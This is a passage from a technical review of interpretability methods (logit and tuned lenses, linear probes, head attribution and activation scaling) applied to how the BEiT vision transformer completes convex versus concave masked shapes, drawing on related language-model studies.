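BEiT's output matrix was trained on vectors from the last layer. Training did not directly push earlier layers to store information in the same directions. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call changes in these directions between layers representational drift. They compared how the entries of the residual vector vary together at different depths in Pythia 12B, a language model, and found that layers further apart were less alike. The final layer often differed sharply even from the ones just before it.

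Early readings also leave out whatever the later layers add to every input. If BEiT's last layer added +2 in favour of dark tokens at every hidden patch, whatever the image showed, a patch that scored 0 just before that layer would finish at +2 without any influence from the dart. This would look like the shift in Arnold and Gröbner's curve. Repeating the measurement with the white darts proposed earlier could reveal such a constant shift.

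Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others in GPT-Neo-2.7B, another language model, by comparing the lens's average probabilities over many texts with the average probabilities at the output. For most layers the difference was 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. A difference of 4 bits means that the output typically gives a token about 16 times the probability that the lens gives it, when tokens are weighted by their output probability. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. Arnold and Gröbner report no such measurement, so zero on their curve may not be BEiT's neutral point at every layer.

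### Translating early layers with the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, places a learned translator between an intermediate layer and the output matrix W:

tuned-lens logits at layer k = W · LN(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual vector after layer k, and LN is the final normalization. The matrix Aₖ converts the directions used at layer k into those used by the output matrix, and the vector bₖ can make up for what later layers add on average. Training adjusts only Aₖ and bₖ, with the model frozen, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

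For BEiT, each translator would have about 590,000 parameters to learn, compared with 6.3 million in a new output matrix. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on language models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions were less biased than those of the logit lens and closer to the models' final output.

In model B, a translator could learn to move the second slot into the first, and the tuned lens would then give a score of +2 from layer 0 onward. In model A, the hidden patch contains no information about the image before layer 5, so until then a translator can at best return roughly the average prediction, the same for every image.

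If a tuned lens is trained on the darts, its constant vector bₖ could produce a convex preference at layer 0 without any information about the dart, because BEiT usually completes the darts as convex. Training the translators on masked photographs would reduce this risk. Researchers would also need to check that the lens's score rises and falls with the model's final score from dart to dart.

Even a well-trained translator can give an answer too early, and so can a linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the tuned lens is designed to find what a model is likely to predict and may skip the intermediate steps of the computation. If the last layer of model B ignored the second slot and compared the visible patches from scratch, the tuned lens would still return +2 at layer 0.

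Belrose and colleagues addressed this problem by identifying the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removing them from the model's own activations. Removing them also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. This result supports using the tuned lens in language models, but a translator for BEiT would need its own test.

The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens may also not carry over to visual information. *LatentLens* (2026) compared the two on image patches inside language models, measuring the share of patch vectors each method made interpretable. The tuned lens raised the average share by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder, and did worse than the logit lens in the other three. Those models output words, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well a translator would predict BEiT's visual tokens.

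### Turning activations into pictures

For a vision transformer trained to classify, the logit lens can only translate activations into class labels, which leaves out much of what the layers represent. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) decoded activations into pictures instead. It studied the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator that can turn the encoder's output into a picture. The encoder is a CLIP vision transformer with 48 layers and 16 heads per layer.

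They first used an existing method, the Diffusion Lens, which normalizes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and passes it to the generator as if it were the final output. With ImageNet photographs, the generated picture began to resemble the input only around layer 30. A transformer's early layers can thus be unreadable through its output even when the images weren't designed to be ambiguous. This weakens the case for treating BEiT's flat curve as a sign of competition, but the evidence is limited to eight images and one model, which was trained differently from BEiT.

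The Diffusion Lens worked poorly for single components. Many heads produced similar pictures that looked nothing like the input. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens, which compares a component's output on the image, x, with its output on random noise, x*. During the run on noise, it replaces x* with

x_new = x* + 100 (x − x*)

and keeps the output of every later head and MLP at its value for noise. Only the component's direct contribution can then carry information about the image to the generator. The factor of 100 strengthens that contribution, because small factors gave noisy pictures. With this method, they found contributions from earlier heads that the Diffusion Lens had missed, such as head 4 in layer 36.

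To check the pictures, they removed heads and measured how much the encoder's output changed. Removing a head tended to change the output more if its picture resembled the input, although removing some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because other components compensated. In another test, they pasted a flower onto photographs and removed the heads whose pictures showed it. This moved the output back toward that of the original photograph, and further than removing the same number of other heads at random from each layer did. It worked nearly as well as removing heads chosen by a search that measured the effect of removing them.

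These results support the method for the later heads of one encoder. Early layers remained difficult to visualize, and Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may alter the content and that the generator can introduce its own artefacts. The method also shares the main limitation of logit attribution. Applied to the layer-0 head in model B, it would hold the layer-5 head at its value for noise, so nothing would copy the second slot into the first. The layer-0 head would then appear to contribute nothing, even though it made the comparison.

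## Checking the depth with trained probes

Output projection showed BEiT's preference for convex completions only in the last layer. A linear probe learns a separate direction at each layer, so it can find information that the output layer cannot yet decode. Probes on a wide range of vision transformers find figure-ground information much earlier, usually around the middle layers.

### How a linear probe works

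A researcher runs the frozen model on many images, records the vector f of each patch at one layer, and labels each patch, for example as figure or ground. The probe predicts the label from a weighted sum:

P(figure) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(w · f + b)])

Training changes only w and b, which total 769 numbers when f has 768 entries. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how well a single direction separates the two classes at that layer.

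In toy model B from the previous section, the hidden patch's vector is (0, 2) after layer 0, and the output matrix does not use the second slot. Suppose images favouring the concave completion give (0, −2) instead. A probe would learn a w that points along the second slot and predict the model's choice perfectly from layer 0 onward. It needs both kinds of image to learn this, because if the model completed every dart as convex, a probe could score 100% by always answering "convex".

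Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attribute this to training, which forces the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Vision transformers are not normally trained to output figure and ground as classes, so there is no similar reason to expect figure-ground probes to do best at the last layer.

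### Figure and ground in 25 models

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* fitted a probe of this kind to every layer of 25 models. Some models had learned from object labels, and others from captions, from filling in masked patches, or from matching the outputs of another copy of the network. The researchers used MSRA-10K, a collection of photographs that each show one dominant object, with 80% for training the probes, 10% for choosing the best layer, and 10% for testing. They left out the patches along the contour, which contain both object and background and make up much of the region that Arnold and Gröbner's masks affect.

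On the test photographs, probes on each model's best layer were between 95.8% and 98.2% accurate. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so a baseline that used only a patch's position reached 79.8%. Probes on versions of the models with random weights did far worse than those on the trained models, so most of the information the probes use comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

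The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to images that isolate particular cues. One set kept the outlines of the photographed objects but filled the regions with random textures or colours. The other sets contained random shapes surrounded by background, two regions divided by a parabolic arc, stripes of constant width, or columns with mirror-symmetric edges. The table gives the percentage of patches classified correctly for the base and large versions of BEiT. The "area rule" is given the exact regions and selects the figure by size alone.

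| Test images | BEiT-B | BEiT-L | Position alone | Area rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.8 | 98.0 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| Same outlines, new textures or colours | 92.8 | 95.4 | 79.8 | 94.4 |
| Surrounded shapes | 89.9 | 95.6 | 72.1 | 66.0 |
| Convex against concave | 63.2 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| Parallel stripes | 54.6 | 58.3 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Symmetric columns | 51.0 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 52.3 |

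Several models lost no accuracy when the textures changed, and BEiT-3-L, a later model also trained on text, reached 98.6%. Most models trained on object labels did worse. The texture test alone isn't decisive for BEiT-B, because the area rule outperforms the model. The surrounded shapes are better evidence that BEiT represents shape, since the researchers chose the shapes' sizes and positions so that such simple rules would fail.

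BEiT-B scored 63.2% on convexity, above every baseline but far below its score for surrounded shapes. Even the best model, BEiT-3-L, reached only 73.0%. These displays have a single edge, and Peterson and Salvagio's observers also showed only a weak preference for convex figures in single-edge displays.

BEiT-B's probe was also badly calibrated on these images. Its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every patch a probability of 50%.

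### Decoding convexity without a preference for it

The researchers also trained new probes on each set of artificial images. On the convexity images, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 93.5% for BEiT-B and from 65.9% to 96.3% for BEiT-L. The patch vectors therefore contain much more information about convexity than the figure-ground probe uses.

A small example shows how this can happen. Each patch vector has two slots. The first measures how surrounded the patch's region is, and the second is +1 on the convex side of an edge and −1 on the concave side. Surroundedness is a good cue in photographs, so a probe trained on them might learn the weights w = (3, 0.5). Neither region is surrounded in the convexity images. If the first slot contains only normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in those images, the probe classifies about 57% of the patches correctly. A probe trained on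 the convexity images would ignore the first slot and reach 100%.

The directly trained probe's 93.5% accuracy shows that BEiT-B represents which side of an edge is convex. It doesn't show which side BEiT-B treats as an object, because the probe could have reached the same accuracy with the signs of w and b reversed if the researchers had labelled the concave side as figure. The 63.2% score does bear on which side BEiT-B treats as an object, because the photographs fixed the meaning of "figure" beforehand.

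*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* concludes that surroundedness matters more to how these models separate figure from ground than convexity, parallel edges or symmetry do. That conclusion depends partly on the photographs. If surroundedness or position was usually enough to identify the object, the probe could do so with little weight on convexity, even if the model itself combines both cues. Similarly, for the darts, decoding the convex side of a contour from BEiT's middle layers would not show that BEiT had already settled on the convex completion.

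### Where the probes do best

On photographs, accuracy rises over the first few layers, peaks around the middle, and in some models falls in the later layers. The curves are fairly flat, so a small change in the data could move the peak to a different layer.

Early-layer probes are useful on photographs but perform near chance on the controlled artificial images, probably because they have learned features that merely tend to accompany objects in photographs. In some models, later layers favour the convex region and parallel stripes more strongly than the layer that the researchers selected on photographs. The accuracies in the table may therefore understate the strongest convexity preference in BEiT's layers.

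The researchers suggest that figure-ground information levels off in early layers for easy images and in later layers for difficult ones. If so, the middle-layer peak for photographs is a poor guide to where a model settles ambiguous images, which are designed to be difficult.

### Whether two patches belong to the same object

Separating objects from one another is a related problem. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. An ordinary linear probe is unsuitable for this. Suppose one slot is +1 throughout object A and −1 throughout object B. Adding the slots of two patches gives +2 or −2 when they share an object and 0 when they don't, so no single threshold separates the cases. Multiplying them gives +1 for the same object and −1 for different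 ones. Li, Salehi and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which learns a matrix W for comparing the patch vectors x and y:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the linear probe. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6% of pairs. Four sizes of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, reached between 86.7% and 90.2% accuracy and peaked between 77% of the way through the network and the last layer. CLIP reached 82.9% and peaked 65% of the way through, while a model trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2% and peaked at 39%. The peak depth depends heavily on how the model was trained.

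In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars up to the middle layers of DINOv2-Large. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars together as if they were one object. A separate probe for patch position also became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Information about individual objects can therefore decline while information about their category remains.

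At layer 18, Li, Salehi and colleagues took the part of each patch's vector that their probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. A new segmentation layer trained on the altered vectors outlined individual objects less accurately, and a standard overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead replaced that part with its average over the patch's true object, the score rose to 37.0%. These results suggest that the probe's directions contain useful information, though shuffling other parts of the vectors might also lower the score. The study did not ablate attention heads, so it doesn't identify which heads wrote the information.

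A single accuracy can also hide how limited the information is. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's answer depends strongly on the distance d between patches of the same object:

P(same object | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

The first term fades with distance over a length λ, and c is the level that remains. In DINOv3, the probability for large objects fell from 0.74 when patches were less than three apart to 0.50 when they were at least 22 apart. The decline appeared with linear, quadratic and small neural-network probes, but its size in DINOv3 ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. A change in probe accuracy between layers could therefore reflect a change in range, and its size depends on the probe.

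Results for MAE, a relative of BEiT that reconstructs pixels, depend heavily on the task. On the same-object test by Li, Salehi and colleagues, its best accuracy was 76.3%, only 3.7 points above always answering "different". Singal also found a signal near chance. Yet the large MAE model reached 98.1% in the figure-ground study. A model can separate the main object from the background without tracking which patches belong to which object. None of these same-object tests included BEiT.

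### Heads that follow a contour

Tartaglini and Lepori (*I Walk the Line*, 2026) looked for the heads responsible for one grouping cue, the continuity of a contour from patch to patch. They placed two identical blobs close together, so that models could not tell them apart by colour or shape, and trained the same kind of quadratic probe on seven models. They then rotated the patches within the blobs or shuffled them among the same positions, which breaks the contour but keeps the pixels.

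The models' best accuracies were between 90.4% and 99.0% on intact blobs and between 81.3% and 87.3% on scrambled ones, with chance near 50%. MAE scored highest on intact blobs, so its weakness in photographs doesn't carry over to simple shapes. The difference between intact and scrambled blobs suggests that continuity helps, though part of the difference could arise because the probes were trained only on intact shapes.

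Accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers, but the heads that track contours lie earlier. To find them, Tartaglini and Lepori measured the attention that a contour patch receives from its neighbours:

continuity index = attention when the contour continues / attention when the patch is rotated

They set values below 1 to 1. Most heads with a high index were in the first four layers. Each head's index was similar across blobs, open curves and ImageNet objects, with an average correlation of 0.66.

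In two untrained networks, the index was 1 everywhere except in layer 0, where some heads responded to continuity. Tartaglini and Lepori attribute this to the raw pixel information available in that layer. Arnold and Gröbner's head L0H9 is also in layer 0, so a comparison with an untrained BEiT would help to show whether its behaviour is learned.

Tartaglini and Lepori then ablated the five heads with the highest index in the layers leading up to each probe by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. They measured selectivity, the loss of accuracy on intact blobs minus the loss on scrambled ones. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of heads that matched the original set in the number of heads from each layer. In most cases, ablating the continuity heads had a more selective effect than ablating the random sets in at least one layer per model.

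That is a lenient standard. The comparison plots show the middle half of the random results, so a set of heads with no special role would lie above that range about a quarter of the time at any one layer. Over 12 independent layers, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%. The layers are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but success at one layer is still weak evidence. However, some random sets may have included continuity heads, which would hide a real effect. Tartaglini and Lepori describe the result as positive but "somewhat preliminary". They also measure probe accuracy, so the ablation tests what these heads contribute to decodable information, not whether they change a model's answer.

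### Convexity and layout in masked autoencoders

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined convexity in MAE using principal component analysis rather than a probe trained on labels. This method finds the direction along which activations vary most. On 1,495 photographs, positions along this direction largely separated objects from backgrounds. In drawings with competing convex and concave regions, the convex regions fell on the object side. Adding a margin to one drawing reversed the assignment, which suggests that the rest of the image matters too. But this evidence comes from a few example images, and the researchers call their findings correlational.

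The depth check measured sensitivity to the overall layout of an image. Each test used an original photograph and two versions that kept its local textures but scrambled its layout. A head passed if its activations for the original were the most different of the three. In models trained on labels, scores rose to almost 100% in early layers and then fell. In MAE they stayed nearly constant. In DINOv2 and CLIP they dropped a little in the last few layers.

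Extra training to classify images lowered a CLIP model's layout scores in the last few layers. The BEiT versions in the 25-model study had already received such training on a large ImageNet collection, so part of any late decline in their figure-ground information could come from learning to classify rather than from BEiT's original task.

Li, Wen and colleagues did not ablate heads, but some of them did in a follow-up, *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026). The stimuli were Kanizsa squares with curved sides. In a Kanizsa square, notched discs suggest a square whose sides are not drawn. The researchers set the output of each of MAE's 128 decoder heads to zero in turn and ranked the heads by how much the completion deteriorated on 16 images. They then removed the top heads cumulatively and compared the results with 20 random orders of removal. They ranked and tested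 the heads on the same images, so chance differences could favour the ranked heads, and they limit their conclusions to those images.

### Does a middle-layer peak contradict BEiT's late shift?

Both findings can be true because they concern different patches. The figure-ground probes read visible patches, whereas Arnold and Gröbner read hidden ones, which start with no image content. BEiT may separate the dart from its background in the middle layers and only later use that separation to fill the notch.

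BEiT's design makes that order plausible. Since it has no separate decoder, its last layers may do work that MAE leaves to one.

The measures also differ, and even at the hidden patches, a probe might detect the model's eventual choice several layers before output projection does. The models differ slightly too, because the figure-ground study used versions of BEiT fine-tuned for classification, whereas Arnold and Gröbner needed a version that still predicts visual tokens.

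To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need to take both measurements on the same model and images. BEiT usually completes the darts as convex, so the images should come from the graded series described earlier, with notch depths at which BEiT gives each answer about equally often. At every layer, the researcher would train one probe to predict BEiT's final choice from the hidden patches, and compute the output projection at the same patches.

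If BEiT leaves deep notches open and fills shallow ones, a probe could predict its choice from notch depth alone. The researcher should test the probe on darts with the same notch depth, where BEiT's choices still differ because of position or orientation. Success on these darts would be harder to explain by simple geometry, but the probe should also beat a baseline that uses only the dart's measurements and its alignment with the patch grid.

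If the probe succeeded in the middle layers while output projection stayed near zero, the late shift would mostly reflect when the output layer can decode the choice. If the probe failed until the last layer, the hidden patches would probably receive the relevant information late, and the middle-layer peak for visible objects would not apply to completion. A third measurement could link the two studies directly by applying a figure-ground probe trained on photographs to the hidden patches. If that probe labelled the notch as figure before the output layer favoured dark tokens, BEiT might be using the same representation for both tasks.

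Even if a probe succeeded at an early layer, that would not prove that BEiT uses what the probe finds. A study of counting, discussed later, shows that a probe can decode information that does not affect a model's output.

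## Finding an attention head that shifts the choice and scaling it

To find out what produces BEiT's preference for convex completions, a researcher has to change part of the network and measure how the answer changes. Arnold and Gröbner used logit attribution to choose candidates among BEiT's 144 attention heads. They then multiplied the output of one head, L0H9, by 0.3, which shifted BEiT's completions of the darts from convex to concave.

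Both steps come from research on language models. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a text that named the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland. A model could then answer "London" from the text or "Warsaw" from memory. The researchers looked for heads that favoured one answer over the other, much as Arnold and Gröbner looked for heads that favour dark tokens over light ones.

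### Splitting attention into heads

In symbols, the weighted average that an attention head computes for patch i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight on patch j, and its value vector vⱼ has 64 numbers, a twelfth of 768. The attention sublayer joins the averages from its 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, W_O. (This matrix is separate from the output matrix that scores visual tokens.) The first 64 rows of W_O multiply only the numbers from head 0, the next 64 only those from head 1, and so on. Cutting W_O into 12 slices therefore separates the heads, and head h adds

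oₕ = zₕ W_O⁽ʰ⁾

to the residual stream. The 12 outputs sum to the sublayer's output, apart from a constant that belongs to no head.

As for any other component, a head's attribution is the dot product of its output with the preference direction d:

attribution of head h = d · oₕ

Suppose d = (1, −1) in two dimensions. A head that adds (0.3, 0.1) has an attribution of +0.2 and favours the convex completion, while a head that adds (0.1, 0.4) has an attribution of −0.3 and favours the concave completion. Their joint attribution is −0.1. The corrections for normalization and layer scaling apply to heads as they do to whole sublayers.

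Averaging over many darts gives 144 numbers. Ranking them by size tends to favour late heads, because training fitted the output matrix to vectors from the last layer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note that this kind of attribution becomes less reliable with distance from the output, which is greatest for heads in layer 0. They say this is why earlier studies of language models found compensating components only in late layers.

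### What BEiT's heads showed

Arnold and Gröbner found almost no preference in the early heads except L0H9, which consistently favours the convex completion, though too weakly to decide the result by itself. Some later heads favour the convex completion and others the concave one. Among the concave heads, they single out L9H6. They conclude that the convex contributions outweigh the concave ones overall.

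That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that no attention sublayer has a significant direct effect. Heads with opposite signs can cancel within a sublayer, as in the example above. But if the convex heads outweigh the opposing heads overall, some sublayer totals should be positive, and the flat layer-by-layer curve makes many small positive totals unlikely.

L9H6 also has more than one possible explanation. Arnold and Gröbner interpret it as a sign that BEiT still represents the notch but that the convexity prior outweighs this evidence. Alternatively, L9H6 might work against whichever completion is ahead. Language models have components of this kind. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that late MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter model often lower the score of the most likely next word, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports that word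 is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues measured this opposition more finely in four language models that judged statements true or false. They weakened the main signal behind the verdict in steps and tracked 81 directions in later parts of the networks. As the signal weakened, 52 of these directions opposed the verdict less or supported it more. When they reversed the signal and pushed it well beyond its natural range, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

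Testing L9H6 on darts whose deep notches BEiT leaves open could distinguish the two explanations of the head. It should still favour the concave completion if it carries evidence of concavity, but the convex one if it opposes whichever completion is leading.

### Scaling L0H9

Activation scaling replaces a head's output with a multiple of itself and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

oₕ → α oₕ

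Arnold and Gröbner scaled several heads one at a time, multiplying each head's output by a factor α from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1. At α = 1 the output is unchanged, at α = 0 the head contributes nothing, and a negative α reverses the output's sign.

BEiT's completion of the darts depends on L0H9. In the paper's similarity plot, the darts cluster on the convex side when the head is unmodified (α = 1) and lie on the concave side when it is scaled to α = 0.3. In the example reconstructions, the unmodified model fills the notch and the scaled model leaves it open, so at least in those examples the intervention did not just produce noise.

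It is less clear how strongly the choice depends on L0H9. Arnold and Gröbner give no figures for the head's attribution, the change in the preference score, or the share of darts that crossed the boundary. They don't describe the other values of α or the results for the other heads they scaled. They also don't compare L0H9 with random heads from the same layer, a type of control that *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) repeated 20 times.

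Results at the missing values of α would help show whether scaling down L0H9 removes a convex bias. Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution changed almost linearly with the strength of the signal it responded to, as long as that signal stayed within its natural range. If BEiT behaves similarly, removing L0H9 (α = 0) should give a clearer concave preference than α = 0.3, and doubling it (α = 2) should strengthen the convex preference. If concave completions appeared only near α = 0.3, they would be hard to explain as the removal of a convex bias.

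In Pythia-1.4b, a language model with 384 heads, Yu and colleagues chose a "memory head", head 7 of layer 15, by attribution and by the effect of scaling it on 200 examples. Its best setting was α = −0.7, which they then applied to all 62,992 pairs of countries and capitals. The share of answers that followed the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that came from memory fell from 43% to 4%. They tested many more examples than they used to choose the head and α, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the result. Arnold and Gröbner describe no separate set of darts for choosing α, although their program could easily generate one.

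However, the large effect did not transfer beyond the task used to find the head. When Yu and colleagues used the same head and α on facts from other domains, both kinds of answer became rarer and the model gave more invalid ones. The head's weights mostly promoted geographical words. The name "memory head" was therefore too broad, and "convexity head" might be too, since L0H9 has been tested only on darts.

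### A small direct effect and a large total effect

McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways to measure a component's influence. Let S be the preference score:

direct effect = S (head changed, all other components held at their original outputs) − S (original)

total effect = S (head changed, all later components recomputed) − S (original)

Scaling L0H9 measures a total effect, whereas its attribution approximates a direct one. If the normalization factor stays fixed, the connection between them is

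change in S = (α − 1) × attribution of the head + changes in the attributions of later components

Arnold and Gröbner call L0H9's contribution weak and its effect decisive, so scaling the head must change the result mostly through later components. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that L0H9 has an attribution of 0.05. Scaling its output to 0.3 times the original directly removes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 from the preference score. If the score fell from +1 to −0.5, the total change would be −1.5, and later components would account for −1.465 of it, about 42 times the direct part.

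The later components need not each change much. L0H9 is followed by the MLP of layer 0 and another 11 layers, for a total of 132 heads and 12 MLPs. If a change of −1.465 were spread evenly over these 144 components, each would account for about −0.01, which would be nearly invisible on a map of head attributions. The change could also be concentrated in one or two late heads. Arnold and Gröbner could find out which by comparing the attributions at α = 1 and α = 0.3 in the runs they already have.

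L0H9 can also influence the answer without writing anything useful to the hidden patches. It updates every patch, including the visible ones, and later heads carry information from the visible patches to the hidden ones. In a network like BEiT, a component's output at a visible patch has no direct effect on the answer at a hidden patch, so L0H9's attribution does not capture this route. A researcher could scale the head only at the hidden patches, then only at the visible ones, and see which reproduces the shift.

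### The seeding hypothesis

Arnold and Gröbner propose that L0H9 acts as a seed. On this view, the early layers have no clear preference, but L0H9 biases the residual stream slightly toward convexity. When late heads support different completions, this bias decides the outcome. Weakening L0H9 removes the bias, so the visible evidence of the notch determines the completion instead.

The small direct effect and large total effect fit this account, since a seed would act mostly through later layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a head in layer 9 passes a country's name to the position where the model predicts the capital, and a head in layer 10 seems to amplify that signal. The amplifying head acts one layer later, whereas BEiT's choice becomes visible 11 layers after L0H9.

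But early components often have this profile, whatever their function. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a language model on 1,209 factual prompts and found that the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. All later layers build on the output of the early ones. L0H9 might therefore supply general information about contours or brightness, and BEiT might complete the notch differently because it has lost some of that information.

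This rival explanation can account for a change in one direction as well as a general decline. If BEiT has less information about the dart, it may default to the white of the background, which counts as a concave completion. Scaling down a general-purpose head could then look like removing a convexity prior.

When a component is removed, later ones tend to compensate, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. In the invented numbers for L0H9, later components add to the loss instead. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" when the score is for a correct answer. A dart has no correct completion, so the preference score alone can't show whether BEiT's later layers used sound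 information to reach a different result or worked poorly with damaged information.

### Contours and brightness in early layers

Layer-0 heads can be important for ordinary image recognition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, removed heads one at a time from a 12-layer classifier and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, heads 4 and 9 of layer 0 were among the most important for its predictions. In head 4, each patch attends almost entirely to itself. Without this head, the correct label for a photograph of a macaw dropped out of the model's top five. (The classifier's head 9 has no special connection with BEiT's L0H9, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary in each trained model.)

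Brightness is an especially plausible signal for the darts. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), a transformer that treated each pixel as a patch already picked out the foreground of objects in the attention maps of its first four layers. According to the paper, low-level signals such as colour values can be enough for this. Such signals are always enough in Arnold and Gröbner's black-and-white images.

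BEiT's design also limits what L0H9 can compute. Since all hidden patches start from the same mask vector, the query at a hidden patch in layer 0 depends only on its position. The head can gather content from visible patches, but each value vector it averages comes from a single patch. An average can easily represent how dark the surroundings are, but whether a contour bends inward depends on how edges in several patches relate, which is much harder to capture this way. L0H9 is therefore more likely to supply information that later layers use to compute convexity than to compute it itself. Its attention weights also depend on the content of the visible patches, though, so it might still compute a simple cue to convexity.

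L0H9's attribution could be consistently positive even if the head doesn't respond to the dart's shape. *ConViT* (2021) reports that most first-layer heads in DeiT, another image classifier, attend to a patch and its immediate surroundings. If hidden patches in BEiT's L0H9 attend mostly to themselves and other hidden patches, the head adds almost the same vector for every dart. Arnold and Gröbner don't report where L0H9 attends, but a map of its attention weights on a few hundred darts would show whether the hidden patches follow this pattern.

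### Scaling only what differs between two shapes

Ordinary scaling shrinks everything in a head's output, including the parts that have nothing to do with convexity. Ahmad and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing a component's activation on two matched inputs, here called x and x′. They split it into a midpoint, which both inputs share, and a contrast, which differs between them:

m = [o(x) + o(x′)] / 2

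δ = [o(x) − o(x′)] / 2

The output is then m + δ on x and m − δ on x′. A contrast-only test multiplies δ by α and leaves m unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues worked with single activations in language models, but the same arithmetic applies to the output vector of L0H9.

For BEiT, the two images should have equally dark surroundings next to the hidden patches, but their dark regions should have different convex hulls. In one image, the dark region could wrap around the gap like the arms of a dart, so the hull covers the gap. In the other, the same amount of dark area could form a straight band along one side, so the hull excludes the gap. The table uses a single number for the head's output.

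| Treatment of the head | Output, gap inside the hull | Output, gap outside the hull | Midpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary scaling to 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Contrast scaled to 0.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5 | 0.6 |

Both treatments reduce the difference to 0.6, but only ordinary scaling lowers the midpoint. If L0H9 shifts the choice through its response to shape, the contrast-only treatment should also shift the choice. If L0H9 mainly supplies brightness, its outputs for the two images should be nearly equal, so the contrast-only treatment would do little, while ordinary scaling would still shift the choice.

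A head that encodes the position of edges, without favouring convexity, could still pass this test because the edges differ between the two images. The solid triangles proposed earlier as a control can help detect such a head. When the hidden patches lie deep inside a solid black triangle, the visible evidence and the convexity prior both favour dark tokens, so weakening a convexity seed should not change the answer. If scaling L0H9 to 0.3 makes BEiT fill the gap with white, the head supplies something more basic than a preference for convexity. A large drop in BEiT's accuracy on masked photographs, its original training task, would also indicate a general role.

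Scaling each head in turn would show how L0H9's effect compares with those of the other heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes an early study that removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, a language model, and found that most contributed little to its performance. Scaling each head in BEiT to 0.3 would take only 144 passes over the darts. It could also reveal early heads with no attribution but a large total effect, which a search based on attribution would miss.

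A head may be important even if its effect in such a survey is small. Li, Wang and colleagues found a head in layer 1 whose removal strongly changed its own layer's output but barely changed the classifier's predictions. In this head, each patch attends to the patch above it. They conclude that the head is important, but that removing it has little effect on predictions because a head in layer 2 does nearly the same thing.

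### How an early head can shift a late choice

Although L0H9 matters so much, the preference score stays near zero until the last layer. This is difficult to reconcile with one version of the seeding hypothesis, in which later layers steadily amplify L0H9's contribution. If L0H9 adds 0.05 along d and the final score is 1, the score must grow by a factor of 20 over 11 layers, or about 31% per layer. It would reach 0.20 after layer 5 and 0.76 after layer 10, so the rise should be visible well before the last layer.

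The seed could instead travel in directions that the output matrix doesn't use, as in toy model B. L0H9's output at each patch is a vector of 768 numbers, and the head's attribution measures only one combination of them. If BEiT works this way, L0H9's small attribution may be incidental, and Arnold and Gröbner may have found an influential head through a part of its output that hardly matters.

An early head can also shift a choice that the network makes late. Suppose the visible patches in a toy network again carry evidence of strength 3 for the convex completion and 1 for the concave one. One layer-0 head writes the convex evidence into the visible patches for later layers to use, and another does the same with the concave evidence. Nothing reaches the hidden patch until layer 5, where a head subtracts the concave strength from the convex strength and writes the result, +2, into that patch.

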